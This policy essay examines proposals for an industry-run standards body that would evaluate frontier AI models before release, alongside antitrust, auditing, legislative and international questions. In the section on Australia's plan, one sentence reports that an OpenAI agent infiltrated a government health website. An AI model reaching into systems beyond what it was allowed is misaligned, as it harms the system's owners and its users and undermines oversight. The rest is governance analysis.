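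Demis Hassabis proposed using benchmarks to determine which models count as "frontier" models, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Developers of frontier models would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted the proposed watchdog to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports.

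Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that AEF-1 suggests for an independent evaluation. But "up to" 30 days is a maximum, and a company that handed over its model three days before release would also comply, so a standard would need to set a minimum instead.

Even with a short review deadline, the body would need enough staff to review several models at once. If six companies each submit four models a year and every review takes 30 days, two models will be under review on average. If submissions arrive at random, five or more will be under review about 5% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because companies often release models in response to each other. With separate teams for cyberattack, biology and deception, five simultaneous reviews would need 15 teams.

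The three testing areas also leave out most ordinary harms, so this body's approval would not mean a model was safe for the general public.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the proposal within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in a June essay for something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with legal power to block unsafe models. But Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They differed mainly over who should hold that power.

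That difference matters because FINRA's authority comes from the law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, and the SEC has to approve most of its rules. A body that copied only FINRA's funding would have the weakest part of the model without the two features that compensate for it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The administration considered a version with government supervision. In July it was weighing an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's version, the regulator would have reported to the SEC, according to Scripps News. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call that summer.

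A draft executive order then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to open opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

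According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how companies carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the testing needed and wanted to supplement its work, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the testing. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round, though their models could come under the standard later if they crossed a capability threshold. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan doesn't set out any enforcement powers.

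At least one news aggregator has claimed that the authority has formally launched. Neither the companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed this by early December 2026, so it is safest to treat the authority as a plan.

The White House accord of 29 September gave the companies a second forum. It commits its signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Meta and Nvidia signed it, although their chief executives had opposed the supervised body. If the accord's meetings and the new authority produce different standards, a company could choose whichever is easier to meet.

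### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree on when to release products, or on how good those products may be, risk breaking competition law. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, which begins with Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down.

Some agreements are much riskier than others. Three companies that agree to use the same self-harm test still compete over who does best on it. If they agree that none of them will release a new model before March, their customers get fewer products and the companies save money. That agreement looks a lot like a cartel, even if the motive is safety. An agreement on the acceptable level of harm falls in between, because it keeps dangerous products off the market but can also keep out a smaller rival that can't afford the safeguards.

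Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere scored lowest in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, so it also has an interest in who writes the standard, but his complaint could still be right.

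An industry body could reduce the problem by opening its meetings to smaller companies, publishing the reasons for each criterion, and letting each developer choose its own release date. A rule to slow down the whole industry would be much safer legally if it came from a government.

### For and against letting the industry write the standard

The companies know the most about their models, employ most of the people who can test them, and have the money. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. An industry body could start work within months, whereas Congress has passed no law of this kind.

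Another argument for an industry body is its independence from the government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. A president could use such a regulator to punish a company he disliked or to approve a friend's model without proper scrutiny. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the Fable 5 order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company, according to TechCentral. But creating an industry body wouldn't remove the government's export-control powers, so it would protect companies only from regulators that don't exist yet.

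*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues against industry authorship by comparing companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this kind of conflict by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Critics still worry that the public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest and that the board can drift from the public's priorities.

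In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He points out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties.

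The case against letting the three companies write the standard is stronger for the parts that set limits than for the parts that describe methods. Outsiders can check how the companies count unsafe replies and propose a better way, but choosing a limit also depends on values.

The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a way to use the industry's money without letting the industry choose the limit. Three functions would be separate from the start: writing the specifications, building the testing infrastructure, and carrying out the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which would define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay, perhaps through MLCommons, for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. This seems the best of the proposals, though it leaves open who the outside funders would be. A government could fund the specifications,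 but they would then depend on its annual budget.

### What has become law

By early December 2026, several US states had binding rules, but the proposals to require independent evaluation before release had not become law.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
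| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed | Framework for independent verification bodies; registry and independence rules for AI auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety duties for developers of advanced models |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Begins in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board review |
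| California's November recommendations | Not law | State-set baseline, independent testing and emergency shutdown |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Not law | Federal standards, and an independent audit before release |
| Australian AI Standards | Announced, with no draft law | Mandatory independent evaluation, enforced by a new regulator |

In *United States*, Tam describes the state laws and notes that the bipartisan proposals in Congress had yet to pass. He lists duties to publish, report and submit to audits, but no maximum rate of harm.

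On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled recommendations that a group of experts had advised on. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains that Cantwell's framework would have NIST write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would bar developers from releasing models before an independent audit.

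Australia announced its plan on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise, so the institute's researchers wouldn't also have to enforce the rules. But the announcement includes no thresholds or start date, and a duty to allow evaluation doesn't determine what happens if the evaluator finds a problem.

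### Checking compliance

Independent evaluators can test only what a company lets them access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A company can therefore choose a friendly evaluator or limit a critical one to a few days. A standard could remove some of this discretion by listing the minimum access evaluators must have before a company can claim compliance: the model with its safeguards off, the company's own test results including the bad ones, a sample of usage logs, and interviews with staff the evaluator chooses.

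Under a timetable that the White House announced on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor would therefore start work before the standards were due. Payment is also a difficulty, because the company chooses and pays its auditor. If an audit firm has four clients of equal size and one leaves after a harsh report, the firm loses a quarter of its income.

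One remedy is to have every developer pay a levy into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, so that no company can dismiss an auditor over an unfavorable finding. The body that assigns the auditors would also have to be independent. If the planned authority accredits the auditors, the companies under audit will help decide who is qualified to audit them.

Personal ties are harder to avoid because so much of the expertise is in the companies. The working group reportedly discussed a list of possible scientific advisers, including Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. 李 reports that the group hadn't approached everyone on the list. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. It would be more practical to publish the ties and bar people from judging any company that has paid them in, say,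 the last two years.

A detailed public report on how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a target for spies. But the US government has been too secretive. Scripps News calls the government's voluntary review of new models "opaque" because the government has not disclosed which models qualify or how the review works. An auditor could withhold the exploits and still publish which version it tested, for how long, with what access, who paid, what it concluded, and whether any of its staff disagreed.

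In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The first level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The fourth is continuous verification that is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

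Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 90% of dangerous replies about self-harm. This is roughly what an auditor might be able to establish at each level:

| Level | What the auditor might establish about the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tested version met the claim, if the information the company supplied was accurate |
| 2 | The company's internal records and staff also support the claim |
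| 3 | The company is unlikely to have left out important results or other versions |
| 4 | The claim remains true over time, even if the company has tried to hide problems |

Level 1 is probably enough for a feature that the developer can quickly switch off. Something close to Level 4 would be appropriate for a claim that a model can't help build a weapon, because a company's mistake or lie could kill thousands of people. However, continuous checks that can withstand deception would be hard to build, and even a perfect Level 4 audit wouldn't determine whether 90% is enough.

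### National standards for models used worldwide

If an American body approves a model, people in Lagos, Delhi and Sydney will use it too. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's framework gives no African government a say in the body that would decide which models reach African markets.

India has a similar problem despite being one of the largest markets. No Indian organisation is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users, according to the Hindustan Times opinion column *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. A test written in California may not reveal whether a chatbot understands a farmer who hints at suicide in Marathi. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026.

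Other countries could write their own standards, and many have begun to. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the result so far as a "cacophony". If 30 countries each required a review of 20 working days, one after another, the reviews would take 600 working days, or well over two years. Parallel reviews would be faster, but each country would need specialists that even the United States has trouble finding.

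Agreement between governments has been patchy. Canada and five other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. They promised some independent testing and common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the US and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a coalition of willing regulators. On 4 December King Charles presented principles, supported by Hassabis and others, that make developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation.

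The largest gap in the American proposals is enforcement against Chinese developers. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every advanced model, but he doesn't explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit to them. Even if that body kept a Chinese company's app out of American app stores, Americans could still download the weights of open Chinese models.

A workable compromise would be for countries to share the tests whose results vary little from place to place and handle the rest themselves. Whether a model can design a pathogen hardly depends on where the user lives, so countries could accept one another's tests for that. Each country could then add tests in its own languages and set its own limits for ordinary harms. India would need perhaps a dozen language specialists and some clinicians instead of a complete laboratory. But a country without a laboratory would have to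 trust another country's results on the most dangerous capabilities, and it may not be allowed to see the evidence.

### Changing the tests and the limits

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released two versions of Astra 11 weeks apart, whereas ISO normally reviews a published standard at least every five years. A release standard has to change more often than that, but if it is too easy to change, whoever controls the changes can decide which models pass.

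A standard works better when different people control different parts of it. Evaluators could replace prompts after every round of testing without asking for approval. A technical committee could change the scoring or the judge model once a year, after publishing a draft and answering objections. Changing a limit on harm could double the number of people a product is allowed to hurt, so only the authority that chose the limit should be able to change it, not a panel of engineers editing an appendix. The authority should also have to give its reasons.

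Emergencies need a separate rule. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every chatbot, the committee should be able to add a test for it within days. To prevent abuse, the addition could expire after 90 days unless the committee confirms it through the normal process. The committee should be able to use emergency powers only to make the standard stricter, because a company that wants a looser limit can wait for the normal process.

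Results from different versions of a test also have to stay comparable. Suppose the limit is 10 unsafe replies per 1,000 prompts. The committee runs the old prompts and a new set on five open-weight reference models and finds that the new set produces on average 1.5 times as many unsafe replies. The old limit of 10 is then equivalent to about 15 on the new set. Keeping the limit at 10 would make the standard a third stricter without a vote.

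The conversion is only approximate. If the five ratios range from 1.2 to 1.9, a model that scores between 12 and 19 on the new prompts might have passed or failed under the old ones. Evaluators could also run the old prompts on those models. The committee also has to keep adding newer reference models. Prompts that a small model from 2025 handles badly may be easy for a large one from 2027, which would make the ratio wrong for the models that matter most.

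Developers need to know which version of the standard applies to them. The simplest rule is to judge a model by the version in force when the developer submits it, with an exception for emergency additions. Companies might then rush to submit unfinished models just before a limit gets stricter. The standard can discourage this by treating any substantial later change to the model as a new submission, and by making every approval expire, so that a model approved under the old version has to meet the new one within six months.
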